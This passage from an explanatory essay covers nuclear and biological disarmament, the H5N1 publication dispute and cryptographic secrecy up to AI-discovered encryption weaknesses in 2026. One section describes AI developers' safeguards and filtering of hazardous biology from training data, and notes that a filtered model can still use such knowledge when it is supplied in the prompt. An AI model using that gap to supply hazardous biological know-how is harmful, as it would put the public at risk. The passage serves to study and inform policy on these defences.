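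Domestic politics explains the timing better. De Klerk acted within weeks of taking office, while preparing to negotiate an end to white rule. Many people suspected that his government did not want to leave nuclear weapons to a government led by the African National Congress (ANC), the main movement against apartheid. The Institute for Science and International Security recorded at the time that the ANC greeted his announcement with suspicion. The destruction of the documents supports the view that the government wanted to deny the ANC the bomb. But the government left the uranium in the country, where its successor would inherit it, so this cannot have been its only motive.

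Stumpf also argues that American pressure backfired. In 1976 the United States stopped supplying fuel for a South African research reactor and kept the money South Africa had already paid for the fuel. He thinks this pushed his government towards the bomb, and he says the official change from peaceful explosives to weapons came in about 1977. The inspectors dated the change to 1974. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *South Africa’s Nuclear Weapons Program* quotes de Klerk giving the same year. If they are right, the fuel cut-off may have hardened the government's attitude, but it came too late to be the original reason. Isolation may have helped more at the end, by giving South Africa something to gain from disarming.

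Ukraine is a poor fit for the theory that states disarm when threats recede. It had a much stronger neighbour, and some Russian politicians already claimed Crimea. Sagan used Ukraine as his example of norms at work, because joining the treaty let a new country present itself as a respectable member of the international community. Ukraine's 1990 declaration supports his view, since it came before anyone offered a deal. But Ukraine was also short of money, could not fire the missiles, and faced pressure from both Washington and Moscow. Norms probably made the decision easier to defend at home than if Ukraine had simply given in to pressure.

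Pressure explains Libya best. Kelley thinks the 2003 invasion of Iraq made Gaddafi fear he would be next. However, Libyan officials had offered to discuss their weapons programmes in 1999 and approached Britain again just before the invasion, so they already wanted to escape sanctions. The programme was also going badly. Montgomery cites a suggestion that Gaddafi had wanted it as a bargaining chip as much as a weapon, in which case trading it away served one of its purposes.

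Alliances help to explain why West Germany and Japan did not build nuclear weapons, but they do not explain these three decisions, because no nuclear power had promised to defend South Africa, Ukraine or Libya.

### Does disarming invite attack?

The objection to giving weapons up is that Ukraine gave up its warheads and Russia invaded it, and Gaddafi gave up his programme and died in a war that Western governments had joined. Nobody has attacked North Korea, which kept its weapons.

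Pifer replies that Ukraine did not have a working deterrent to give up. The factories that maintained the warheads were mostly in Russia, and replacing them would have cost a huge amount. He also doubts that NATO, the European Union or most other countries would have had warm relations with a Ukraine that insisted on keeping the warheads. His argument is convincing about the 1990s, but it can't show whether Russia would have attacked a Ukraine that had built its own arsenal despite these obstacles, or whether Russia would have let Ukraine build one.

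Ukraine can still be criticized for settling for too little. Leonid Kuchma, the president who signed the memorandum, told Averre that he had trusted the international order and could not have foreseen how Russia would change under Vladimir Putin. He now wants any future agreement to specify exactly who will do what in each situation. But in 1994 the United States had decided not to make a military commitment, so Ukraine probably could not have obtained better wording.

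Libya had even less to give up, since it had not enriched any useful amount of uranium after more than 20 years of intermittent effort. It might well have had no bomb by 2011 even if it had kept trying. Still, a dictator worried about losing power could reasonably note that Gaddafi was overthrown less than eight years after the deal. The governments that bombed him had not promised to keep him in power, but that would do little to reassure a ruler considering a similar offer.

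South Africa is the counterexample. It disarmed without any promise of protection and nobody has attacked it, mainly because by then it had no enemy likely to try. Disarming seems safe for a country that faces no serious threat. The objection is strongest for countries that still face one, which are also the ones other governments most want to disarm. The attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026, when it had no bomb, will have made threatened countries harder to persuade.

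### What remains afterwards

Ritchie accepts that no process can make disarmament completely irreversible, because a country determined enough to rebuild will probably manage it. South Africa would have a head start because it kept the most important material, highly enriched uranium. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) estimated the stock at about 330 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium and 55 kilograms enriched to 80 per cent. That would have been enough for six or seven bombs of the old design. Some has since been used to make medical isotopes. BusinessTech reports that the United States has repeatedly asked South Africa to give up the rest and that South Africa has refused. The energy minister confirmed in 2024 that the country still had it, according to Bloomberg's *South Africa Still Owns Highly Enriched Uranium, Netwerk24 Says* (2024). By contrast, the United States removed even a single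 storage cylinder of uranium hexafluoride from Libya. Kelley attributes the difference to trust, since the treaty allows any member to own such material under safeguards.

The people who had worked on the weapons were harder to account for. Half the staff of South Africa's newest weapons laboratory lost their jobs in 1991, and the better qualified looked for work wherever they could find it. When Kelley visited in 1993, the former bomb factory was making magnets of a size and strength suitable for centrifuges. He thinks this work may have helped Khan's network, though he doesn't show that any of the magnets reached it.

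The South African government destroyed about 12,000 documents, according to South African History Online. Burning designs keeps them from other countries and from a future government, but it also removes evidence that inspectors need. The agency's team recommended keeping the remaining archive for only three months, in case of further questions, and then destroying it. Kelley's first lesson from all his inspections is to destroy nothing until someone has analysed it thoroughly. The agency later lost most of its daily files from South Africa, and a clerk destroyed some of those that turned up again.

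Inspectors returned to the main South African sites in 2004 and found the equipment dispersed among other industries. The agency did not formally conclude that all the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use until 2010, 19 years after South Africa had joined the treaty. Such conclusions can be wrong. In 2014 Iraq reported several kilograms of uranium compounds that it had never declared, two years after the agency had reached the same conclusion about Iraq. According to a parliamentary answer published by People's Assembly, instruments at the South African store send data to Vienna around the clock, and inspectors still visit, sometimes without notice.

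## Biological weapons: renunciation without inspection

Inspectors can check South Africa's leftover uranium because the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave an existing agency that job. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspectors. It followed a decision by the United States to give up its own biological weapons without asking for anything in return.

### Nixon's decision

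The United States had worked on biological weapons since the Second World War, with a laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland and a factory in Arkansas. On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the country would destroy its stocks and do only defensive research. Three months later he extended this policy to toxins, the poisons that living things produce.

The decision came out of a review that Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, had ordered in May. Congress and the public had become hostile to chemical and biological weapons, partly because American forces were using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. Scientific advisers told the White House that germs act too slowly and unpredictably to be much use in battle, and that nuclear weapons already deterred a biological attack. Nixon's speechwriter William Safire recalled him saying, "If somebody uses germs on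 us, we'll nuke 'em." The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the option of using biological weapons.

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who knew Kissinger, argued that the United States had more to lose than to gain if biological weapons spread, because they could give a poor country the power to kill on a scale that otherwise required nuclear weapons. He warned that an American programme would show other governments that the weapons were worth having, and that its discoveries might leak.

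The United States lost little by giving up the weapons, because it kept its nuclear arsenal. A country without one would have lost more. Nobody outside the government checked that the United States had done what Nixon promised. In 1975 a Senate committee revealed that CIA officials had kept a small stock of shellfish toxin despite his order.

### A ban without inspectors

Britain proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons in 1968 because talks on chemical weapons were stuck. Its draft would have let the United Nations investigate complaints that a country had used the weapons. The Soviet Union opposed a separate treaty until March 1971, then accepted one without that provision. Governments signed the treaty in April 1972, and it came into force in 1975. It has 189 members, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

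Members of the Biological Weapons Convention promise never to develop, make, stockpile or acquire biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful or protective justification. The same bacteria can therefore be legal in a vaccine laboratory and illegal in a weapons laboratory. A member that suspects another can complain to the Security Council, but any permanent member can veto action there. American officials knew they could not verify the treaty, but they accepted it because the United States had already given up its biological weapons and they thought a cheater would gain little.

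Nuclear safeguards depend on counting material, but that does not work for living organisms, because a sample too small to be noticed missing can be grown into a large stock. A factory that makes vaccines could also make a weapon, and inspectors cannot rule this out just because they find no proof. The Nuclear Threat Initiative points out that modern plants clean their equipment so thoroughly that even inspectors who arrive at short notice may find none.

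### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union signed the convention in 1972 and then greatly enlarged its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation founded in the early 1970s that officially developed vaccines and other medical products. The Federation of American Scientists cites an estimate that the programme had at least 47 laboratories and test sites and more than 40,000 workers, 9,000 of them scientists.

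In April 1979 an anthrax outbreak killed 68 people in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals, according to The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab*. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The first Western report of a germ accident appeared that October in a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt, according to the National Security Archive. Early in 1980 the American government publicly suggested that germs had escaped from a military laboratory. Some American allies and independent experts thought the evidence was thin, according to the Los Angeles Times (1992). Meselson was among those who found the meat explanation plausible.

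After the Soviet Union collapsed, Meselson led a team that went to the city to investigate the outbreak. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994) showed that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the military laboratory. Livestock had died farther along the same line, and the wind had blown in that direction shortly before the outbreak. Contaminated meat was unlikely to have produced this pattern. By then Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979, had admitted as Russia's president that the military caused the outbreak. In 1992 he also acknowledged the weapons programme and ordered an end to it.

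The Soviet Union hid the size of its programme for about fifteen years, although news of the accident got out within a year. When Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected in 1989, he revealed an effort ten times as large as American or British intelligence had estimated. Kremlin documents published by Hoffman (2010) show Soviet leaders debating how to keep the programme hidden while the American and British governments protested. Even Biopreparat's managers did not know about the highest-level decisions, according to the National Defense University.

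This is partly why nobody can say for certain what the weapons were for. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* notes that the standard history leaves open why the Soviet Union wanted them and whom it meant to attack. Deterrence is an unlikely motive, since a secret weapon cannot deter anyone. Some Soviet officials apparently believed that Nixon's renunciation was a trick, and without inspections the United States could not show them that it wasn't. The former diplomat Raymond Garthoff reported in 2000 that American intelligence had fed Moscow false reports of a continuing American programme. If he is right, the deception may have encouraged the Soviet programme that the treaty was supposed to prevent.

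Inspectors might not have caught the Soviet Union. American and British experts who visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991 came away convinced that the programme was offensive, even though their hosts restricted what they saw. But Pasechnik had told them where to look, and inspectors working from a list of sites the Soviet government had chosen to declare would have had a harder time. Regular visits would at least have forced the Soviets to hide more of the work, which would have slowed it and given more people a reason to talk.

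In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit one another's sites. The visits stopped within a few years because of disputes over access, and Western teams never entered Russia's main military laboratories. Russia now denies that it ever had an offensive programme, but the United States says Russia still has one.

South Africa also broke the convention, which it had joined in 1975, by starting a secret chemical and biological programme in 1981. But most members appear to have kept their promise. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a report by an observer of the talks, notes that biological weapons never became as widespread as people feared and gives the convention much of the credit. The convention may deserve less, because generals in many countries probably had the same doubts about the weapons as Nixon's advisers.

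### The attempt to add inspection

Iraq's biological programme worried the coalition that fought Iraq in 1991, and it persuaded many governments that the convention needed checks. United Nations inspectors arrived that year, but Iraq did not admit to making biological weapons until 1995. The decisive evidence was foreign suppliers' records, which showed that Iraq had bought far more nutrient for growing bacteria than its hospitals could use. Inspectors had been able to uncover the programme, but it took them four years in a defeated country that could not legally refuse them entry.

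*Back to the Future for Verification in the Biological Disarmament Regime?* (Revill, Borrie and Lennane, 2022) describes the negotiations that followed. In 1993 a group of government experts reported on 21 possible measures and concluded that combinations of them would strengthen the convention. Diplomats began work on a binding protocol in 1995. Their draft eventually contained more than 1,000 passages in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. In 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, wrote a compromise text to conclude the negotiations.

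The United States rejected the protocol on 25 July. USINFO's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) gives the reasons the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, presented in Geneva. He said that the United States alone had thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of relevant sites, and that they changed too often for anyone to keep a complete list. He argued that countries would declare a nearly random selection of these sites, and that inspectors would visit a random sample of that selection, mostly in countries unlikely to cheat. He also said that visits could expose trade secrets and defensive research and were unlikely to catch anyone.

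Mahley contrasted this with chemical weapons. The chemicals needed to make them come from a limited number of recognisable factories, so a country can declare every factory, and an undeclared one is suspicious. The 1946 plan for atomic energy relied on the same kind of warning, or "red light". In biology, almost any sizeable laboratory could be misused, so finding an undeclared one would prove nothing.

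The protocol's supporters hoped that declarations, visits and investigations of suspicious sites would together make a government less confident that it could hide a weapons programme. They did not expect routine visits to uncover one. Mahley's figures are a good argument against trying to inspect everything, but a much weaker one against investigating a particular site after a defector or an intelligence agency has pointed to it.

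The American government also had its own secrets to protect. Six weeks later the *New York Times* revealed secret American biodefence projects, and critics thought some of them came close to breaking the convention. Drug and biotechnology companies feared the theft of their methods, and unlike the chemical industry they had no history of making weapons to feel guilty about. But the industry was divided, and CSIS, a Washington research institute, recruited more than a dozen of its senior scientists and managers to plan trial inspections.

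Tóth's text might have failed even if the United States had not refused it. In May 2001, China, Iran, Pakistan and four other countries had asked to resume negotiating from the disputed draft. Some delegations also wanted members to drop their export controls against one another, which the United States would not accept.

In *The Chemical Weapons Convention as a Model for WMD Elimination*, Dando and Whitby (2025) find it hard to avoid concluding that the two decades since then were wasted. Revill and colleagues are less sure that the old protocol would suit present conditions. They would begin with a new expert study of how to check compliance, along with clearer procedures for handling accusations. Both would be easier to agree on than inspections, but neither would have revealed much about Biopreparat.

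Members put verification back on the agenda in 2022, when they set up a working group on strengthening the convention. The group decides by consensus, so a single country can block a result. It failed to finish its report in December 2025 (CBW Events, *Closure of WG7, some reflections*, 2025), and two further sessions in 2026 did not complete it. By the end of August 2026, members had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 per cent of the text (CBW Events, *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections*, 2026). Iran and Russia had raised objections in the preceding sessions. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) identifies limits on transfers of biological materials and technology as one of the hardest disputes, much as they were in 2001.

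The group's last scheduled session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026, with five days to settle the rest before a review conference in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, had warned in August that the process "risks imploding" without an agreement. Even if members agreed on everything, the text would create no inspectors, only one body to review scientific developments and another to promote cooperation. Its nearly finished passage on verification mainly lists what members might discuss later.

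### Why published knowledge was not enough

Few groups have managed to use biological weapons, and neither secrecy nor inspection explains why, since much of the relevant science is in journals that anyone can read. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, had great wealth, thousands of followers and several trained scientists. It tried repeatedly in the early 1990s to attack people with biological agents, but no one is known to have been hurt. By contrast, its release of the chemical nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 killed more than a dozen people and injured thousands.

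Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, and his colleagues interviewed imprisoned members of the sect and published their findings in 2011. They found that the sect had chosen people more for loyalty than experience, and that its leaders learned little from failure. The sect also seems never to have had a dangerous strain of anthrax, so it probably failed for lack of access to materials as well as lack of skill. Danzig's team was not reassured, because a careless group had kept trying for years without the police stopping it, and a later one might be luckier.

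State programmes had similar trouble despite having far more money. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a political scientist, interviewed former Soviet and American weapon scientists for *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). She found that their knowledge belonged to teams as much as to individuals, and that written instructions often failed when a new group tried them. Organisation mattered as much as talent, and programmes did well when specialists could work together for years and talk freely, which secrecy discourages. The Soviet Union's rules for hiding its work from foreigners also kept its own laboratories from learning from one another.

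Kathleen Vogel argues in *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013) that intelligence analysts overestimate a threat when they look only at published methods and available equipment. She studied experiments whose publication had alarmed security officials, including the laboratory synthesis of poliovirus in 2002. Success had depended on practical skills that the scientists had built up over years and could not convey in a paper. Like the nuclear designers whom MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed, biologists learn much of their craft from one another.

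These findings apply best to outsiders. In the autumn of 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax to American politicians and journalists, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the army's biodefence laboratory, who killed himself before he could be tried. A panel of the National Research Council found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax had come from. If the FBI was right, the government had given the attacker, for defensive research, the skill and material that Aum Shinrikyo lacked.

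Biology is also getting easier. Companies sell kits and services for work that once needed a specialist, so an obstacle that stopped a sect in 1993 may not stop one today. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Vogel would answer that new tools require new skills. They are probably right about large weapons programmes, but a group that wanted to kill a few dozen people would need much less skill.

### The dispute over H5N1

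In late 2011, scientists and officials had to decide how dangerous it would be to publish two papers on H5N1, a strain of bird flu. The virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from one person to another. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had made versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers usually use as a stand-in for people. They submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

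In December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the American government, asked the journals to print the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let others repeat the work. The board could not enforce this request. The journals held the papers back, and in January 2012 leading flu researchers announced a pause in such experiments, which was planned for 60 days but lasted a year.

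Supporters of redaction argued that a pandemic could kill millions, so even a small chance of misuse outweighed the benefit of printing every detail. Many more people could copy the work than could have invented it, and some of them might cause an accident. Opponents replied that health officials in countries with bird flu needed the details to recognise dangerous changes in the virus. Fouchier had already described his results at a conference, and many scientists had seen the manuscripts. Skilled virologists could probably have worked out the rest, now that they knew it was possible.

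The board had imagined that the full papers could go to scientists with a good reason to see them, but no system existed for choosing those scientists. Such a system would have had to comply with export and freedom-of-information laws. In February, participants at a World Health Organization meeting, most of them flu specialists, favoured full publication after a delay.

At the end of March the board changed its mind and voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's revised paper, and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. Members said the revisions made the risks and benefits clearer. Fouchier's paper now explained, for instance, that ferrets infected through the air had not died. Officials had also briefed the board on secret intelligence, and the government had just announced a new policy for reviewing risky research. One dissenter, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, complained that the meeting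 had been arranged to produce that result. The papers appeared in May and June.

No misuse of either paper has come to light, but that proves little, because the people able to use them were mostly flu researchers. The most convincing objection to redaction was that by the time the board saw the manuscripts, the experiments were finished and too many people knew about them. The Dutch government instead made Fouchier apply for an export licence before sending his paper to *Science*. It granted the licence, but he spent years challenging the requirement in court.

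### Research rules and AI models

After the H5N1 experiments, American policy shifted towards reviewing research before funding it. In May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that could make a pathogen more infectious or deadly, and to end funding for it in countries such as China and Iran. He gave officials 120 days to write a new policy, but they missed the deadline. The order mostly did not cover privately funded work.

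The same order called for stricter screening of synthetic DNA, which companies make for laboratories from sequences the customer supplies. Screening checks both the sequence and the customer, so it is a form of material control. It makes a published sequence harder to turn into a physical sample but does not restrict publication. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a biotechnology law with similar checks. A buyer can still avoid them by ordering from a supplier in a country without such rules.

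AI models raise the publication problem again, because a model can explain what a paper leaves out and answer follow-up questions. In May 2025 Anthropic released a model with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic training make biological weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution that July. Both companies use automated filters to block dangerous requests.

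The evidence on whether AI models can supply practical skill is still thin. In a trial published in February 2026, 153 novices attempted a series of ordinary laboratory tasks. Those with access to models from mid-2025 were no more likely to complete the core series than those with only the internet, although they did somewhat better on most individual tasks. Very few people in either group finished, which fits Vogel's findings on hands-on work. Models have improved a great deal since mid-2025, so the trial is a poor guide to what they can do now.

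Some researchers would rather keep dangerous knowledge out of an AI model from the start. In 2025 a team from EleutherAI, a research group, and the British government's AI Security Institute removed documents about hazardous biology from the text used to train small models. The models did much worse on questions about that subject but about as well on others. They also resisted considerable further training meant to put the knowledge back. In February 2026 another group proposed in *Science* that the most dangerous biological data, such as measurements linking changes in a virus to how well it spreads, should have graded access controls before anyone trains a model on them.

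The 2025 team found that a filtered model could use the missing information when they put it in the prompt. One that can search the internet may therefore find much of what its developers removed, unless somebody also restricts the original documents.

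## Cryptography: secrets that need no materials

Restricting knowledge is almost the only way to control cryptography, the science of making and breaking codes. A new cipher, or a new way to attack one, is mathematics that fits on a few pages. It requires no material that a state could restrict, such as uranium or a bacterial strain. Some attacks need a lot of computing power, but computers are on sale everywhere. Tacit knowledge also matters less than it does in a bomb programme, because a mathematician can check a method on paper. How long a cryptographic secret lasts therefore depends mostly on leaks and on how soon somebody else has the same idea.

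Cryptographers have good reasons to keep quiet. A government that can break a cipher gains most while the cipher's users still trust it, and it does not want foreign governments to have ciphers it cannot break. James Ellis worked for the branch of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, that protected the government's own messages. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, he contrasts his profession with the rest of science, where work gets its value from publication.

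### Public-key encryption

In the 1960s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a key, secret information that set up the cipher the same way at both ends. Distributing keys was difficult for the armed forces, but Ellis, like everybody else, thought it was unavoidable, because an eavesdropper who knew everything the recipient knew should be able to read anything the recipient could.

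Ellis changed his mind after reading a Bell Telephone report from 1944. Its unknown author had suggested that the person receiving a call add noise to the line and subtract it afterwards. The caller needs no secret, because the recipient does the scrambling. One night in bed Ellis wondered whether ordinary encryption could work the same way, and within minutes he proved that it could in theory. His secret paper of January 1970 showed that a method existed, but it relied on tables of numbers too large for anyone to use.

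Clifford Cocks, a colleague who was better at number theory, found a practical method in November 1973. It relies on the fact that multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but recovering them from the product is very hard. For example, a recipient might pick the primes 5 and 7 and announce only their product, 35. To send the number 2, the sender raises it to the power of 35, divides by 35 and sends the remainder, 18. The recipient uses the primes to work out how to recover the message. 18⁵ leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7, and 18³ leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5, so the message was 2. An eavesdropper who sees 35 and 18 has to find the primes. That is trivial for 35, but nobody has published a way to find them on an ordinary computer when the product has many hundreds of digits.

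Malcolm Williamson, another colleague, proposed a different scheme in January 1974 and later a simpler one that lets two people create a shared key in public. Both start with the same public number, *x*. One picks a secret number *a* and sends *x*ᵃ, and the other picks a secret number *b* and sends *x*ᵇ. Each then raises the number they received to the power of their own secret number, so both get *x*ᵃᵇ. At each step they keep only the remainder after dividing by a large number, which makes it very hard for an eavesdropper to work out *a* from *x*ᵃ.

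American academics soon found all of this for themselves. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published the general idea and the key exchange. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT published a method almost identical to Cocks's, now called RSA after their initials. Ellis's references give the dates:

| Idea | Secret British paper | Open publication | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
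| Encryption without a shared key | January 1970 | June 1976 | 6 years 5 months |
| A practical method using prime numbers | November 1973 | April 1977 | 3 years 4 months |
| The simple key exchange | August 1976 | November 1976 | 3 months |

The last figure is too low, because Williamson thought of the exchange well before he wrote it down.

GCHQ admitted its discoveries only in December 1997, a month after Ellis died. Diffie accepted that the British had made them independently, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*. Nothing suggests that the academics worked from a leak. *So who invented public key encryption?* (2019) recounts that when Diffie asked Ellis about the work, Ellis told him that "you people made much more of it than we did". Public-key encryption is most useful to people who have never met, such as a shop and its customers on the internet,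 and a secret agency had few such users.

### Differential cryptanalysis

In the early 1970s a banking customer asked IBM for a way to protect messages between cash machines and a central computer. The resulting cipher became the Data Encryption Standard, or DES, which the American government adopted in 1977. The government published the whole cipher but not the reasons for its design. Coppersmith (1994), a member of the IBM team, explained them in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*.

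DES scrambles a message in 16 rounds. Each round mixes in part of the key, then uses eight tables to replace groups of six binary digits with groups of four. An attacker who doesn't know the key can't follow a single message far, because every round depends on the key. Differential cryptanalysis instead tracks the difference between two messages. Adding the same unknown number to two numbers doesn't change the difference between them, and the key in DES cancels out in much the same way.

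The attacker therefore knows the difference between the two inputs to a table without knowing the key. This is useful because some output differences are more likely than others. For one input difference that Coppersmith gives, half of the 16 possible output differences never occur, and one occurs for 8 of the 32 possible pairs, four times as many as if all 16 were equally likely. An attacker who chooses enough pairs of messages can find some that follow the most likely pattern through the rounds, and use them to work out the key.

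The IBM team knew this method by 1974 and designed the tables to resist it. No output difference could come from more than 8 of the 32 pairs, so each table the pattern passes through cuts the attacker's chances to a quarter or less of what they were. Ten tables cut them to about one in a million. After discussing publication with the National Security Agency (NSA), the American code-breaking agency, IBM kept the design rules secret because they would have revealed an attack that worked on many other ciphers.

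Many people suspected that the silence hid a deliberate weakness. Some outsiders worked out several of the design rules from the published tables, but the attack itself did not appear in print until 1990, when Sean Murphy published the method. Biham and Shamir's *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* showed that it could break an eight-round version of DES in minutes on a personal computer. Their later attack on the full 16 rounds needed the target to encrypt about 140 trillion messages chosen by the attacker. Coppersmith wanted to clear DES of suspicion, but this result supports his account, since the cipher is unlikely to have resisted the attack so well by accident.

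### Why one secret lasted longer

Differential cryptanalysis stayed secret for about 16 years, more than four times as long as Cocks's method and two and a half times as long as Ellis's original idea. The most likely reason is that hardly anyone outside government could look for it. Schneier writes in *The Legacy of DES* that when IBM submitted the cipher, nobody outside the NSA had the expertise to analyse it. Academics had to learn to break ciphers largely by practising on published ones, and DES was the first serious one available to them.

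Public-key encryption needed mathematics that any good number theorist already knew. The problem was also easy to state, and the growth of computer networks made it important to people outside the armed forces. After Diffie and Hellman explained what a public-key system should do, the MIT team found one in less than a year. In contrast, no one had told academics that a general attack on ciphers like DES existed.

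Two cases can't establish how long such secrets usually last. They are also a biased sample, because the public hears only about secrets that somebody rediscovered or a government released. An attack that an agency found in 1974 and still keeps secret would be missing from every history of cryptography.

### Restraining publication and exports

Congress never made cryptographic ideas "born secret", as it had with bomb data, so officials had to use other laws. In July 1977 an NSA employee, writing as a private citizen, warned Diffie and Hellman's publisher, an engineering society, that cryptography papers might break weapons-export rules. Hellman's students were due to present papers at a conference that October, but Hellman presented the papers himself on the advice of Stanford's lawyers, because the university could defend a professor more easily than a student.

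In 1978 the government imposed a secrecy order on George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin who had applied for a patent on an encryption device. It lifted the order within months after protests. That year Justice Department lawyers concluded that using the arms-export rules to censor research would be unconstitutional.

The NSA then tried persuasion. In 1981 a group of academics and officials recommended that authors voluntarily send their papers to the agency before publishing them. Authors could ignore its advice, and the agency seldom asked for changes. The arrangement resembled the Breit committee of 1940, but the physicists who joined that committee feared Germany, while many cryptographers distrusted the NSA itself. In 1989 the agency asked Xerox not to publish a paper on new ciphers by Ralph Merkle, a former student of Hellman's. Somebody passed a copy to the programmer John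 Gilmore, who posted it on the internet. Voluntary review also had no influence over foreign researchers such as Biham and Shamir in Israel.

Export controls had more effect. The government classed encryption software as a weapon, and in the early 1990s companies could easily export mass-market programs only if their keys were no longer than 40 bits (binary digits). Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so DES, which used 56-bit keys, had 65,536 times as many as a 40-bit system. In 1995 a French student used idle computers to find a 40-bit key from the export version of the Netscape browser in eight days.

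The controls were awkward to apply to something that could be printed. In 1994 officials let the engineer Phil Karn export a textbook containing encryption programs, but not a disk with the same programs. Phil Zimmermann's free program for encrypting email, PGP, reached the internet in 1991 and quickly spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years before dropping the case. His supporters later exported a new version as printed books and scanned the pages in Europe.

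By the late 1990s American companies complained that they were losing sales to foreign rivals, and online shops needed strong encryption. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 foreign encryption products from 35 countries. That same year, in a case brought by the mathematician Daniel Bernstein, a panel of federal appeal judges ruled that the constitution protected source code as speech. In January 2000 the government allowed exports of encryption of any strength to most foreign customers after a single review. Later that year it chose a Belgian design to replace DES.

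The controls probably helped the NSA for some years, because many companies found it easier to sell one weak product everywhere than to maintain two. But that also left Americans with weaker protection, and the weak methods stayed in use long after the law changed. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites into using export-strength encryption.

### The unpublished discoveries of 2026

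On 2 December 2026 the NSA and two other American agencies announced that AI companies had privately told them of discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). But the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods meant to withstand quantum computers, which could one day break RSA.

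The next day Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said the discovery was new and valid, but he would not name the affected algorithms (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). His agency had learned of the discovery from the Americans through classified channels. He did not expect criminals to be able to use it.

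On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies did not publish their methods or say exactly when they found the weaknesses.

Many people confused these findings with research that Anthropic had published on 30 November. An AI model had found a theoretical quantum attack on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, writes in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) that the attack would need a quantum computer larger than the universe. NIST (2026), the American agency that sets the standards, assessed the research and remained confident in the standards. Anthropic could publish the attack in full because nobody can use it, and publication lets other cryptographers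 look for improvements before anyone can use it. The companies could not safely publish full details of a weakness in encryption that people already rely on.

### What the warning gave away

The agencies did not say which encryption was weak, but outsiders made a plausible guess within hours. The NSA had told operators to look for several methods outside its approved lists, including all elliptic curves except two large ones. Elliptic-curve encryption resembles Williamson's key exchange, with points on a curve in place of powers. The NSA still accepted the larger of these curves and RSA with long keys as stopgaps. Valsorda (2026) inferred from this pattern, in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, that the smaller 256-bit curves, which protect much of the web, were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought.

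Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, cautions that the NSA usually recommends only one method of each kind, so a curve left off its list is not necessarily insecure. The head of the internet company Cloudflare, who said his company had been briefed, advised people to assume that RSA was affected too, but Bellovin thinks the NSA's continued acceptance of RSA suggests that AI has made no progress on factoring large numbers. According to Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a source he trusts that one 256-bit curve was broken.

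Cryptographers call a cipher broken if an attack takes less work than expected, even if it is still impractical. The best published attack on a 256-bit curve takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. An attack that took 2¹⁰⁰ steps would be about 270 million times faster but still out of reach for nearly everyone. If the agencies expect the attack to improve, their calm is therefore consistent with their urgency.

A rival government now knows that a weakness exists, that an AI model can find it, and roughly where to look. Georgy Flerov had far less information in 1942, when he noticed that articles on fission had disappeared. But American officials could not have avoided giving something away, because somebody has to warn people to replace weak encryption, whereas a secret bomb design has no public users to protect.

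Christopher Soghoian, a privacy and security researcher, thinks officials revealed too little. Companies do not know which systems to fix first, and he fears that rushed upgrades will cause failures. He wants the government to brief independent cryptographers and let them speak. Officials could reply that their advice to move to post-quantum methods is right whichever older algorithm is weak, so naming the weak one would mainly help attackers. That argument was reasonable on 2 December but weakened once so many experts had publicly named the same curves.

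### Whether AI shortens the time to rediscovery

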